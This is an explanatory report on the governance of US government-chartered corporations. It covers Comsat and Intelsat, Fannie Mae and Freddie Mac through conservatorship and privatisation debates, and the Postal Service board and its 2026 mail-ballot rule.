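The FCC protected the carriers' business. In 1966 it ruled that Comsat should normally sell channels only to carriers, which then resold them to the public. It opened an inquiry into Comsat's prices in 1965 but did not order a reduction until 1975.

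ITT sold a large block of shares in 1967. The carriers still had six directors although they now owned much less than half the company, so Comsat asked Congress to change the rule. In 1969 Congress passed Public Law 91-3, which reduced the number of carrier directors in steps as the carriers' holdings fell.

In December 1972 the FCC told AT&T that it would have to sell its Comsat shares before it could do more in domestic satellites than rent capacity from Comsat. AT&T sold all its shares the following June. Shareholders had to elect the board in May, before the sale, so the carriers agreed to nominate three people chosen by Comsat's managers instead of AT&T's own candidates. The FCC's condition ended the largest conflict of interest on the board because AT&T wanted to expand in domestic satellites more than it wanted to keep its shares.

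### The President's three directors

Lyndon Johnson's first choices for Comsat's board were Frederic Donner, the chairman of General Motors; George Meany, the head of the AFL-CIO trade union federation; and Clark Kerr, the president of the University of California. Donner was still on the board in 1975, when the White House (1975) announced his reappointment for two years. After Meany died, Jimmy Carter chose another AFL-CIO officer, who had once been Meany's assistant, according to *Communications Satellite Corporation Nomination of Thomas R. Donahue To Be a Member* (Carter, 1980). Ronald Reagan chose a public relations executive who had worked on his campaign and in his White House, according to The American Presidency Project's *Nomination of Robert M. Garrick To Be a Member of the Board*. These choices suggest that presidents cared more about a nominee's standing with business, labour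 or the White House than about knowledge of satellites.

Neither the Act nor Loevinger, who had proposed these directors, specified what they were supposed to do. Loevinger said they represented "the government's interest", but he had no particular kind of person in mind. The directors' role interested lawyers from the start, and Herman Schwartz wrote about it in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1965.

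The directors appointed by the President probably owed their legal duties to Comsat. Bruce Sundlun, the governor of Rhode Island, asked the state's Supreme Court whether he could stay on Comsat's board without breaking a ban on holding federal office. In *In re Sundlun* (1991), the justices advised that he could, because a Comsat director's duties were "not to the community in its political capacity but rather to COMSAT itself". Shareholders had elected Sundlun to his current term, so the opinion did not directly concern presidential directors. But the justices also cited Robert Kennedy's opinion that the President's appointees were not federal officers, and the Act gave those appointees no separate duties or powers.

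A presidential director therefore could not safely vote to cut prices or serve an unprofitable country just because the President wanted it. A commentary published by the law firm Young Conaway (2017) calls this a "fiduciary bind". The law requires the director to serve the shareholders, while the politician who made the appointment expects something else. If the director supports a policy that costs the company money, other shareholders may sue.

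Schrader expected the three to hold the balance of power between the carriers and the public shareholders. They could do so only when the two groups voted against each other, which seldom happened. Breslow, who attended board meetings for many years, said the directors settled disagreements before voting and almost always acted unanimously. The only major dissent he recalled came from a Comsat executive who opposed a partnership with IBM.

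Breslow had also heard of one close vote before the share sale, when presidential appointees still made up the whole board. The board was about to hire a New York bank to handle transfers of Comsat's stock, but a member who headed a Chicago bank insisted that his own bank get the work, and it did. Breslow called the result a disaster for the company. This is the only decision he described in which a presidential appointee visibly changed the outcome, and it served the appointee's business instead of the public.

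Presidential directors may have had influence that the minutes do not show, since a board that works by consensus can drop a proposal before anyone votes on it. But there is no good evidence that they changed an important policy. Loevinger himself came to think it "an illusion" that institutional arrangements could preserve a particular interest. Congress nevertheless used the device again in 1968, when it let the President appoint some of the directors of the newly private Fannie Mae.

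### Intelsat and its votes

Comsat could not build a global network without other countries' permission to land signals in their territory. In August 1964 the United States and ten other countries signed interim agreements creating Intelsat, a consortium whose members would jointly own the satellites. Each country owned its ground stations. Comsat represented the United States and also managed the whole system, designing the network and placing the contracts.

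Intelsat gave each member votes in proportion to its share of the investment, and some writers have since proposed the same rule for an international AGI project. Comsat began with 61 percent, Western Europe had 30.5 percent, and Australia, Canada and Japan shared 8.5 percent. New members could take up to 17 percent in total, which would reduce every existing share proportionally. Comsat's share could therefore fall no lower than about 50.6 percent, which is 83 percent of its original 61.

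An important decision needed the votes of the largest member, Comsat, plus another 12.5 percentage points, which at the start meant 73.5 percent. The other members together had only 39 percent, so they could not pass one without Comsat, and Comsat needed support from at least one large European country or several smaller members. European governments accepted these terms because only the United States could launch the satellites, but they disliked giving one American company a veto and the management contract. They also complained that American manufacturers won most of the work.

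Intelsat's first satellite, Early Bird, went up on 6 April 1965, less than three years after Congress passed the Act. It could carry 240 telephone calls at once, more than all the Atlantic cables combined could carry in 1962. By July 1969 Intelsat's satellites covered the Atlantic, Pacific and Indian Oceans, in time to broadcast the first Moon landing around the world.

Comsat's charter only partly explains this speed. NASA had already tested the same kind of satellite in 1963 and 1964 at public expense, and AT&T had been ready to pay for its own system. But AT&T favoured many satellites in low orbits, which ground stations would have to track across the sky. Early Bird flew much higher and kept pace with the Earth's rotation, so it stayed over the same place. Levin reproduced estimates that a ground station would cost $1.3 million for satellites of this kind and $9.4 million for low ones.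 Comsat ordered Early Bird before the carriers' directors joined its board, and a company controlled by AT&T might well have built the more expensive system first.

Permanent agreements replaced the interim ones in February 1973. Investment shares now followed each member's use of the satellites, and no member could cast more than 40 percent of the votes on the board of governors. A major decision needed the support of either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, regardless of their share of the votes. Comsat therefore lost its veto. With 40 percent of the votes, it could block the first route alone, but it needed three other governors to block the second.

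Intelsat appointed its own director general, and Comsat's management contract ended in 1979. As other countries used the network more, Comsat's share fell to about a quarter in the 1980s and about a fifth by the late 1990s. The one-country-one-vote rule applied only in a separate assembly of governments, which dealt with general policy and long-term aims.

### From public purpose to private sale

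Comsat's managers could see from the early 1970s that Intelsat would need them less, so they looked for other business. The company offered satellite links to ships and American customers and bought an environmental consultancy. The FCC made Comsat put some of the new work into a separate subsidiary so that overseas callers would not subsidise it. The President still appointed three of Comsat's directors when it bought into the Denver Nuggets, a basketball team, in 1989 and bought an ice hockey team in 1995.

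Congress had given the government many ways to stop Comsat from harming competitors or overcharging customers, but few ways to make it keep pursuing the aims set in 1962. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop conduct inconsistent with those aims, but that power was of little use against a company that still provided its satellite service and spent its spare money elsewhere. Congress could also amend the charter, but did so mainly to suit changes in ownership.

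Rival satellite companies and new fibre-optic cables weakened the case for a protected network in the 1980s and 1990s. In 1998 the defence company Lockheed Martin agreed to buy Comsat for about $2.7 billion. The Act still limited ownership, so Lockheed could at first buy only 49 percent. In March 2000 Congress removed the limit and set terms for privatising Intelsat, and Lockheed completed the purchase that August. Comsat became a subsidiary and no longer had public shareholders or directors chosen by the President.

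Intelsat became a private company in July 2001. A small intergovernmental body remained to check that the company kept serving poor and remote countries. That December, sixteen months after completing its purchase of Comsat, Lockheed decided to leave the telecommunications business. It sold Comsat's operations in pieces.

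## Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Unlike Comsat, which raised its capital from private investors, Fannie Mae began as part of the government. Congress turned it into a shareholder-owned company in 1968 and created a similar company, Freddie Mac, two years later. Both could borrow cheaply because lenders expected the government to rescue them if they failed. They failed in 2008, and the government has controlled them since.

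### From government subsidiary to private company

The Reconstruction Finance Corporation set up Fannie Mae in 1938 to buy government-insured home loans. A lender that sold a loan got its cash back at once and could lend again. In 1954 Congress gave Fannie Mae a new charter with mixed ownership. The Treasury held preferred stock, and lenders that sold loans to Fannie Mae had to buy its common stock.

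In 1967 a presidential commission recommended a single federal budget that would count lending by government bodies as spending. Every mortgage Fannie Mae bought would have added to the deficit, which the Vietnam War was already widening. In 1968 Congress split the corporation in two. Ginnie Mae, a new government corporation, took over the subsidised housing programmes. Private shareholders took over Fannie Mae, and its borrowing no longer counted in the budget. Fannie Mae kept buying much the same loans with borrowed money, so the change affected the government's accounts more than how the company operated.

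The President kept the right to appoint five directors, first out of 15 and later out of 18, and could dismiss them only for good cause. Like Comsat's presidential directors, they were a minority. George W. Bush stopped filling the seats in 2004, and Congress abolished them in 2008.

Congress chartered Freddie Mac in 1970 to expand the market in existing mortgages, according to the Real Estate Roundtable's *Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the Future of Housing Finance*. At first it mainly served savings and loan associations, and its directors were the three members of the board that regulated those associations. In 1989 Congress gave it shareholders and a board like Fannie Mae's.

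The two companies bundle most of the loans they buy into mortgage-backed securities, sell these to investors and charge a fee for guaranteeing the payments. They also earn money from some mortgages they keep, which they fund by issuing their own debt.

### How the implicit guarantee worked

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had to state on their bonds that the United States did not guarantee the debt. Investors had good reasons to disregard this. Congress had exempted both companies from state and local income taxes and from registering their securities with the SEC, and had allowed the Treasury to lend each of them up to $2.25 billion. Banks could hold the companies' debt almost as freely as government bonds. In 1987 Congress had also rescued another government-sponsored enterprise, the Farm Credit System.

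The tax and regulatory exemptions were worth about $1 billion to Fannie Mae in 2003, but cheap borrowing was worth far more. *Updated Estimates of the Subsidies to the Housing GSEs* (Lucas and Torregrosa 2004), a Congressional Budget Office paper, compared the enterprises' interest rates with those of financial firms with similar credit ratings. The enterprises paid 0.41 percentage points less on their debt and 0.30 points less on mortgage-backed securities.

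A company that borrowed $1 trillion to hold mortgages, at an interest rate 0.4 percentage points lower than its rivals paid, would save $4 billion a year. Lucas and Torregrosa estimated that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac lowered mortgage rates by 0.25 points. With that reduction, borrowers would gain $2.5 billion a year, or $500 on a $200,000 loan, and the company would keep $1.5 billion for its managers and shareholders. Wayne Passmore, a Federal Reserve economist, estimated a reduction of only 0.07 points. Borrowers would then gain $0.7 billion a year, or $140 on the same loan, and the company would keep $3.3 billion.

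Both estimates start from the gap between rates on larger "jumbo" loans and rates on loans small enough for the companies to buy, up to $333,700 in 2004. Passmore also allowed for other causes of the gap, such as differences in credit risk. This makes the lower figure more convincing, if Passmore measured them well.

The Congressional Budget Office's totals give the present value of all future savings on the securities issued in one year, whereas the example gave annual savings. For 2003 the total was $23 billion, including the subsidy to the Federal Home Loan Banks, which lend to mortgage lenders. Borrowers received $13.6 billion, and Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac kept about $6.3 billion, a third of the subsidy to the two companies. If the enterprises replaced the securities as they matured, as they usually had, the total would be $46 billion. Fannie Mae disputed the estimates. Congress never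 had to vote for this money, because it reached the companies through lower interest rates.

Cheap borrowing would have been less dangerous if the companies had held more capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. A 1992 law required capital of only 2.5 percent of the assets they held and 0.45 percent of the securities they guaranteed. In the example, $25 billion of capital would support $1 trillion of mortgages. The $1.5 billion of retained subsidy would alone give shareholders a 6 percent annual return, but a loss of 2.5 percent on the mortgages would eliminate their capital. Lenders would normally charge such a company more, but here they did not because they expected the government to repay them.

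The companies could increase their profits by borrowing more, and they kept a larger share of the subsidy on mortgages they held than on those they only guaranteed. In line with this incentive, Freddie Mac's own mortgage holdings grew from 6 percent of its outstanding debt and securities in 1990 to more than 42 percent in 2003. By then Fannie Mae had assets of just over $1 trillion. As the companies grew, their failure would have done more damage, so lenders could feel safer in expecting a government rescue.

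### What borrowers gained

The companies' defenders had a good case for the early decades. Before a national mortgage market developed, home buyers depended on how much money local lenders had. Inman's *Fannie, Freddie government perks worth billions* (2004), an article from a property news service, credited the two companies with making home loans much easier to get. They also helped lenders offer 30-year loans at fixed rates. Local savings associations take a large risk when they fund such loans with short-term deposits, and many failed when interest rates rose around 1980.

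By the 2000s the case for government support was weaker, because borrowers with jumbo loans could also get 30-year fixed rates without help from either company, usually at rates about a quarter of a percentage point higher. Holtz-Eakin (2005), then director of the Congressional Budget Office, told the Senate that the housing market no longer needed the legal provisions that investors treated as a guarantee, and proposed gradually making the companies fully private.

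The average gap between interest rates on jumbo and other mortgages in normal years understates what Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac offered in a crisis. When private investors stopped buying mortgages in 2007 and 2008, the gap widened to more than a percentage point. The two companies kept buying, though by late 2008 they could do so only with the Treasury's money.

### A regulator that depended on appropriations

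The 1992 law also created a safety regulator inside the housing department, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO). The companies paid fees to cover its costs, but OFHEO, unlike bank regulators, could spend the money only after Congress appropriated it each year. Freedom from appropriations had loosened Congress's control over the Tennessee Valley Authority, but here the yearly appropriation weakened the government's control over the companies, because they could lobby the committees that set their regulator's budget.

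The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the 2008 crisis, found that the two companies spent more than $164 million on lobbying between 1999 and 2008. Fannie Mae also opened offices around the country, where members of Congress could help announce local housing projects.

OFHEO missed the first big accounting scandal. In June 2003 Freddie Mac announced that its three top executives were leaving. A new auditor had questioned its accounts, which turned out to have understated profits by about $5 billion, partly to make earnings look steadier. In April 2004 Freddie Mac had still not published its 2003 accounts, so Lucas and Torregrosa had to leave its tax exemptions out of their estimate for that year.

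The regulator, OFHEO, then examined Fannie Mae and reported in September 2004 that it, too, had broken accounting rules. OFHEO said managers had put off $200 million of expenses in 1998, which allowed executives to collect their full bonuses. The SEC told Fannie Mae to correct its accounts, and the chief executive, Franklin Raines, left that December. Fannie Mae later reduced its reported profits for past years by $6.3 billion and paid $400 million in penalties.

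In 2006 OFHEO accused Fannie Mae's lobbyists of trying to obstruct this examination. OFHEO said they had prompted members of Congress to request an investigation of the agency and had sought a clause in a spending bill that would have cut its budget until its director was replaced. OFHEO was a party to the dispute, and in 2012 a federal judge dismissed investors' fraud claims against Raines for lack of evidence that he had meant to deceive them. But whatever Raines intended, Congress's control of OFHEO's budget gave the company a way to threaten its examiner.

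The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2005 to replace OFHEO. The bill would have let the new regulator collect fees from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and spend them on its operations, according to the Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate. The Senate never voted on its own, stricter version. The Associated Press later reported that Freddie Mac had secretly paid a consulting firm $2 million to campaign against the Senate bill. Congress created the new regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), in July 2008 and let it spend its fees without an appropriation.

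### The rescue of 2008

By July 2008 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were close to failure. They had bought riskier loans in the middle of the decade to win back business from Wall Street firms. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission calculated that at the end of 2007 they owned or guaranteed $75 of mortgages for every dollar of capital.

The same law allowed the Treasury to put money into the companies. A week before it passed, the Congressional Budget Office (2008) thought the Treasury would probably never use this power, and estimated the expected cost at $25 billion. The Treasury needed the power within six weeks. The companies owed or guaranteed more than $5 trillion of debt, much of it held by banks and foreign central banks, and few other buyers of new mortgages remained. A default could have caused lenders to fail and stopped most home sales, so the government had no acceptable way to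 refuse the companies money.

On 6 September 2008 the FHFA put both companies into conservatorship, in which a regulator takes over the powers of a failing company's directors and shareholders to keep it in business. According to the Office of Management and Budget, the Treasury promised each company up to $100 billion the next day, raised the limit to $200 billion in May 2009, and raised it again that December. The implicit guarantee protected lenders, who were repaid in full, but not shareholders, whose shares lost nearly all their value.

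The crisis commission concluded that the companies contributed to the crisis but were not a primary cause. It found that, among loans to borrowers with low credit scores, about 6 percent of those Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had bought or guaranteed were seriously overdue at the end of 2008, compared with 28 percent of those in private securities. One dissenting commissioner, Peter Wallison, blamed the whole crisis on government housing policy, including its effect on the two companies. The delinquency figures are evidence against that view, but the companies were still at fault for holding so little capital that even moderate losses ruined them.

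### The Treasury's terms and the profit sweep

The Treasury secured terms that strongly favored it, as its *Note 7. Investments in Government-Sponsored Enterprises* (2026) shows. It received senior preferred stock, which is paid before other shares, with a 10 percent yearly dividend on the amount owed. It also received warrants to buy 79.9 percent of each company's common stock for almost nothing.

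By 2012 the companies had drawn about $187 billion, so the dividend came to nearly $19 billion a year. At times they had to draw more from the Treasury to pay it. That August the Treasury and the FHFA replaced the dividend with a "profit sweep", which gave the Treasury all of each company's net worth above a small reserve. The reserve began at $3 billion in 2013.

Officials said the sweep would keep the companies from borrowing to pay dividends. Shareholders suspected the Treasury had expected large profits. Both companies had just reported a profitable quarter, and in 2013 they paid the Treasury about $130 billion, nearly seven times the old dividend. Much of this came from tax benefits they had earlier written off and could now restore to their accounts. Shareholders challenged the sweep in *Collins v. Yellen*, but in 2021 the Supreme Court held that the FHFA had acted within its powers.

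The Treasury advanced about $191 billion and has received about $300 billion, figures that the investor Bill Ackman used in an interview reported by McAlinden (2026) in *Democrats could weaponize Fannie and Freddie in future, says Ackman*. The $109 billion difference is not pure profit, because the Treasury carried a large risk for many years. The payments also did not reduce what the companies owed, because they were dividends under the contract.

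The Treasury let the companies keep more of their profits in 2019 and ended the sweep in January 2021. But each dollar they keep adds a dollar to the Treasury's claim, which reached $360.3 billion in September 2025. At the end of June 2026 Fannie Mae had a net worth of $116.5 billion and owed the Treasury $234.2 billion before other shareholders could receive anything, according to Fannie Mae's *Form 10-Q* (2026).

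The companies are still outside the official budget, where Congress placed them in 1968. The Congressional Budget Office's *Accounting for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in the Federal Budget* explains that the White House budget office treats them as non-governmental and records only their cash transactions with the Treasury. The Congressional Budget Office counts the estimated cost of their new guarantees in its projections for future years, as it does for other federal mortgage programmes. Although federal control has lasted 18 years, the Treasury leaves the companies out of the government's consolidated accounts because it does not expect that control to be permanent.

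### The regulator as chairman

The Senate confirmed William Pulte, Donald Trump's nominee, as director of the FHFA on 13 March 2025. Four days later the agency removed 14 directors of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and made Pulte chairman of both boards (Inman, *Democrats question legality of Fannie, Freddie board purges*, 2025). The FHFA's general counsel also joined Fannie Mae's board. Ten Democratic senators asked the agency's inspector general to investigate (Chalfant, *Democrats ask watchdog to probe mortgage giant overhaul*, 2025).

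Pulte gained little legal power from this, because the FHFA, as conservator, could already overrule both boards. Fannie Mae's directors owe their duties only to the agency, not to the company or its shareholders. But the change removed outsiders who could question an instruction before the company carried it out. FHFA examiners must now judge the safety of companies that the agency's director chairs. Since *Collins*, the President can dismiss that director at will.

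This leaves the inspector general as one of the few checks on the director, and that office has weakened too. The acting inspector general, Joe Allen, lost his job in late 2025. According to Inman's *GAO Will Look Into Claims Pulte has Weaponized Fannie and Freddie* (2025), lawyers for Letitia James, New York's attorney general, said Pulte had fired Allen for sending prosecutors a complaint that Pulte had improperly obtained her mortgage records. House Oversight Democrats' *Ranking Member Robert Garcia Demands Answers* (2025) attributed the dismissal to the White House. Both accounts come from Pulte's opponents, but Pulte himself announced in autumn 2026 that the FHFA would sharply cut the inspector general's budget (Williams, *In oversight preview, Dems demand FHFA's Pulte testify*, 2026).

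Pulte had also referred several of Trump's opponents to prosecutors over their mortgages, and Democrats accused him of using the companies as a political weapon. GAO agreed to look into the claims. In June 2026 Trump gave Pulte a second job as acting director of national intelligence. In August the administration dismissed a dozen Fannie Mae officials, according to National Mortgage News' *Trump administration dismisses a dozen officials from Fannie Mae* (2026).

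### The postponed share sale

Trump has said that he wants to sell shares in both companies to the public. The Deep Dive's *Trump Renews Push to Privatize Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac* quotes his promise that the government "will keep its implicit GUARANTEES" and that he would keep overseeing them as President. The sale would bring back the main weakness of the old arrangement, in which private shareholders profited from cheap borrowing while taxpayers carried the largest risks. Unlike before 2008, the Treasury now has a written commitment to cover up to $254.1 billion of further losses.

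Selling Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac without some federal support could raise mortgage rates. The two companies back roughly 70 percent of American home loans, according to GBH's *Privatizing Fannie Mae is risky* (2026), and critics fear that a badly managed sale would frighten investors who buy the companies' securities.

The Treasury's claim is another obstacle. New investors are unlikely to pay much for shares that rank behind $360 billion owed to the government. The Treasury could exchange its claim for common stock, which would leave existing shareholders with very little. Ackman, whose fund owns shares in both companies, wants the Treasury to treat the $191 billion as repaid instead. This would be simpler, but it would hand much of the companies' value to investors who bought their shares cheaply.

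Fannie Mae is also $208 billion short of the capital that FHFA rules would require outside conservatorship. The gap narrowed by $7 billion in the first half of 2026 and would take about 15 years to close at that pace. Ackman calls the present capital "more than sufficient" to begin a release. The FHFA could lower the requirement, but its director would then be relaxing a safety rule for companies he chairs.

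Estimates of what Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are worth also differ. In June 2026 Trump suggested that the companies were worth $1 trillion together, while an analyst at the investment bank KBW estimated $200 billion to $250 billion, according to The Real Deal's *Trump claims Fannie, Freddie are worth combined $1T* (2026).

Ackman argued in October that the sale should go ahead by the end of 2027 because a Democratic administration could use control of mortgages against Republicans. Democrats were already accusing Pulte of abusing the same power. But Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, said the government would deal with ownership in "the next year, the year after" (Mueller, *Trump administration punts on releasing Fannie, Freddie*, 2026). *How the push to privatization fell apart* (Pascus, 2026) reports that the push had collapsed by mid-November. The Treasury's warrants expire on 7 September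 2028.

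## The Postal Service and its Board of Governors

By law, the President may dismiss governors of the United States Postal Service only for cause, a protection that the Tennessee Valley Authority's directors have never had. Congress created this protection in 1970, when it moved the mail out of a Cabinet department. It helped governors defy one President in 1993 and kept another from replacing the postmaster general in 2021. In 2026 Donald Trump ordered the Postal Service to restrict mail ballots, and it wrote a rule to carry out the order even though he had not dismissed any governors.

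### Why the Post Office left the Cabinet

Until 1971 the Post Office was a department and the postmaster general usually sat in the Cabinet. The job often went to a political organiser. James Farley, for example, chaired the Democratic National Committee while he was Franklin Roosevelt's postmaster general. Presidents appointed local postmasters with the Senate's consent, usually on the recommendation of a member of Congress or the local party. The dismissal of one of these postmasters, in Portland, Oregon, led to *Myers v. United States*.

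The department's managers also had little control over the business. Congress set postage rates and postal workers' pay, and approved the money for buildings and machines. In October 1966 the main post office in Chicago almost stopped working, and about 10 million items of mail piled up. A few months later a congressman asked Lawrence O'Brien, the postmaster general, whether he controlled his workload, his revenue or his employees' pay. O'Brien agreed that he controlled none of them, and soon proposed turning his department into a government corporation.

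President Lyndon Johnson appointed a commission, led by retired AT&T chairman Frederick Kappel, to study the idea of a postal corporation. In June 1968 the commission reported that the Post Office was a business, although the government ran it like an ordinary agency. It recommended a self-supporting corporation owned by the government and an end to political appointments. Richard Nixon's administration stopped taking party recommendations for postmasters in 1969, but Congress was slower to act on the rest. Its members would lose influence over rates and jobs, and the postal unions did not want to lose their allies in Congress, who voted on their pay.

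On 18 March 1970 letter carriers in New York went on strike over pay, although federal employees had no right to strike. About 200,000 postal workers nationwide joined them, and Nixon sent troops to New York to move the mail. The strike lasted eight days. The settlement gave postal workers a 6 percent raise and promised another 8 percent once Congress had reorganised the Post Office, so the unions had a reason to support the change. Nixon signed the Postal Reorganization Act that August, and the Postal Service replaced the Post Office Department in July 1971.

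### The design of 1970

One aim of the Act was to reduce political influence on the mail, as Judge Indira Talwani of the federal district court in Massachusetts noted in *Memorandum & Order* (2026), one of her rulings on mail ballots.

The President appoints nine governors, who originally served nine-year terms, with one term ending each year. A President who waited for vacancies would therefore have needed more than four years to appoint a majority. Congress shortened the terms to seven years in 2006. A governor whose term has ended may stay for up to another year if the Senate has not confirmed a successor. No more than five governors may belong to one party.

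The governors, not the President, choose the postmaster general, and a majority of the governors in office can dismiss him. The postmaster general and his deputy also sit on the board, which needs six members for a quorum. A President who wants a different postmaster general has to persuade the governors or wait until he has appointed enough new ones.

The 1970 Act gave the Service less freedom than the TVA to set its own prices. It created a separate Postal Rate Commission to recommend rates, which the governors could change only by a unanimous vote. In 2006 Congress renamed the commission the Postal Regulatory Commission and tied most letter prices to inflation. The Service must also ask the commission for an opinion before it changes service across most of the country. The commission has 90 days to reply, according to Talwani, but its opinion is advisory.

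Congress expected the Service to cover its costs from postage, and regular operating subsidies ended in the early 1980s. The Service's borrowing was originally capped at $10 billion, and the cap has been $15 billion since the early 1990s. Congress also exempted the Service from many laws that bind other agencies, including the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires agencies to consult the public on new rules and lets courts strike down arbitrary ones. Congress meant this exemption to help managers run the Service as a business, but it became useful to the government in 2026 for a different reason.

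### Mackie v. Bush

The governors first needed their protection against dismissal in a dispute about a legal brief. In 1992 the Postal Service and the rate commission disagreed over postage rates, and the case reached the federal appeals court in Washington. The Justice Department, which represents most federal agencies, did not want two parts of the government arguing against each other in court. The Service filed its own brief anyway. President George H. W. Bush told the governors to withdraw it and threatened to dismiss those who refused.

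Bert Mackie and other governors sued, and in January 1993, about two weeks before Bush left office, a district judge in Washington temporarily barred him from removing them. The appeals court then allowed the Service to present its own arguments in the rates case. It later cancelled the order protecting the governors because the dispute had ended.

*Mackie v. Bush* therefore left open the main question, whether disobeying a direct instruction from the President would qualify as "cause", which the law does not define. But the order gave the governors enough time to win, and Bush had very little time left in office. A President at the start of his term could have appealed and kept up the pressure for years.

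### Vacancies and Louis DeJoy

For-cause protection does not fill vacant seats. Barack Obama nominated several governors, but Bernie Sanders and other senators blocked some of them, and the board lost its quorum in December 2014. The remaining governors had passed a resolution letting an emergency committee of the remaining members do most of the board's work. The last governor left in December 2016. For the next 20 months, the only members were the postmaster general, Megan Brennan, and her deputy, and nobody had the legal power to replace Brennan. The Senate confirmed two new governors in August 2018 and enough for a quorum a year later.

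By 2020 Trump had appointed every governor in office. That May they chose Louis DeJoy, a former logistics executive who had given large sums to Republicans, as postmaster general. DeJoy restricted late and extra delivery trips to save money, and the mail slowed in the months before an election in which a record number of people voted by mail. After protests and lawsuits, he suspended the changes until after the election. The NAACP, a civil rights group, settled its lawsuit in 2021.

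When Joe Biden became President in January 2021, many Democrats wanted DeJoy removed, but Biden could not dismiss him. Some members of Congress urged Biden to dismiss the governors instead, arguing that their tolerance of DeJoy was sufficient cause, but he chose to fill vacancies on the board. The Senate confirmed three of his nominees in May 2021 and two more a year later, after which his appointees held five of the nine governors' seats.

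DeJoy still kept his job until March 2025. The law prevented Biden from removing him in 2021, but Biden's appointees then held a majority on the board for almost three years, and they decided not to dismiss him, though they could have done so at any meeting. His ten-year plan to reorganise the Service was controversial, but several governors supported it, and Biden could not order them to change their minds.

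### The Commerce Department and David Steiner

In February 2025 Trump said he was considering merging the Postal Service with the Commerce Department. Newspapers had reported that he was preparing to dismiss the governors. The White House denied this, but the board hired outside lawyers in case he tried. A merger would have needed an Act of Congress, because the 1970 Act puts the Service outside any department. Trump did not go ahead with either step that spring.

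DeJoy had already asked the board to look for his successor, and he resigned on 24 March. In May the governors, most of whom Biden had appointed, chose David Steiner, a former chief executive of the rubbish-collection company Waste Management and a director of FedEx, one of the Service's competitors. Postal unions objected to the FedEx connection. Steiner took office in July and told employees that he believed in a self-financing, independent Postal Service and opposed both privatising it and funding it through appropriations.

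The board continued to shrink. By September 2026 it had only four governors: Amber McReynolds (the chair), Derek Kan, Ronald Stroman, and Daniel Tangherlini. Solicitor General Sauer's *Application for a Stay of the Injunction* (2026), filed that month, lists them as parties. Biden had appointed all four, although Kan is a Republican who had worked in Trump's first administration. With Steiner and his deputy, Douglas Tulino, the board had exactly six members, the minimum for a quorum.

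Trump could therefore have gained a majority by filling the five empty seats. Some members of the public wrote to the Service about his nominees, so he had put them forward by the summer. With Kan already on the board, the party limit would have let him add four Republicans, but the fifth new governor would have had to come from outside the party. Dismissing a sitting governor would have left the board without a quorum, as his dismissals at the TVA had done a year earlier.

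### The order on mail ballots

On 31 March 2026 Trump issued an executive order on federal elections. It told the Secretary of Homeland Security to send each state a list of its adult citizens, and the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting officials who issued ballots to ineligible voters. It also directed the postmaster general to propose a rule within 60 days and issue any final rule within 120. The proposed rule had to require special envelopes with a unique barcode for each ballot, and bar the Postal Service from carrying ballots for anyone not on a list for their state.

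Millions of people vote by mail. Eight states and the District of Columbia allow all-mail elections, and 27 more states let any voter request a mail ballot without giving a reason. Talwani found nothing in the evidence before her to suggest that non-citizens had voted by mail, though Trump has long claimed that mail voting leads to fraud.

Under the 1970 Act, the governors direct how the Service uses its powers, and the President has no part in writing postal regulations. The Service could have declined to propose the rule, or proposed only the parts about envelopes. Instead, it submitted a draft to the White House budget office for review and, on 2 June, published a proposal that contained both the envelope standards and the lists.

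Under the Postal Service's system, state officials would submit their envelope designs for approval, then upload the name, address and barcode of every voter due to receive a ballot to a new online portal. When the state brought its ballots to be mailed, postal workers would compare the barcodes with the list. The Service would return any mailing that did not match, and the state could correct it and try again.

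At a Senate hearing on 24 June, Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, asked Steiner whether the Service would mail the ballots of a state that refused to hand over its list. "Under our proposed regulation, no," Steiner replied, according to Michigan Public's *Postal Service says its cash crisis is delayed until at least 2031* (2026). He added that the Service would obey any court orders on the subject.

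More than 200,000 people and organisations commented on the proposal. Some opponents accepted that the Service could set standards for envelopes but objected to the portal and to the refusal of ballots. This distinction was sensible, because the Service had recommended barcodes and special envelopes for years but had still let states that ignored the recommendations post their ballots. The Congressional Research Service's *USPS Ballot Mail Rule* (2026) confirms that many of the new standards had been recommendations before.

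### The rulings of June to September

In early April, 23 states and the District of Columbia sued in Massachusetts, as did a group of organisations led by the League of Women Voters. Twelve states, including Texas and Florida, joined the case on Trump's side. The NAACP also went back to court in Washington to enforce its 2021 settlement.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 25 June | District court, Massachusetts | Found for the states, and barred the government from applying the order to them in the 2026 elections |
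| 1 July | District court, Washington | Blocked the proposed postal rule because it would break the NAACP settlement |
| 17 July | Appeals court, Washington | Suspended the decision of 1 July |
| 25 July | Appeals court, Boston | Refused to suspend the Massachusetts judgment |
| 11 August | District court, Massachusetts | Barred the Service from carrying out the order for the 2026 elections, this time at the request of the League and its allies |
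| 24 August | Supreme Court | Suspended the judgment in favour of the states |
| 27 August and 4 September | District court, Massachusetts | Blocked use of the final rule in the 2026 elections |
| 14 September | Supreme Court | Refused to suspend the order of 4 September |

In July the Service's leaders wrote that the litigation would affect whether they issued a final rule, according to Democracy Docket's *USPS says it’s not implementing Trump’s anti-mail voting order, for now*. They missed the President's deadline of 29 July. On 21 August, ten days after Talwani's second order, the Service issued the final rule, *Ballot Mail For Federal Elections* (2026). It put the rule into effect the same day, explaining that a delay would endanger its use in the November election, but said it would not apply the rule to that election unless a higher court lifted the injunctions.

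Raja Krishnamoorthi (2026), a Democratic congressman from Illinois, told Steiner to resign. He pointed out that Talwani had barred Steiner by name from "initiating or completing rulemaking", and that Steiner had promised the Senate he would obey the courts. Krishnamoorthi had the stronger argument, though the Service had a partial answer. Talwani had written that her orders did not prevent a rule for elections after November 2026, and the Service had promised not to use its rule before then without permission. But she was describing a rule for later elections only. The Service's rule covered November, and the Service had hurried to finish it in time.

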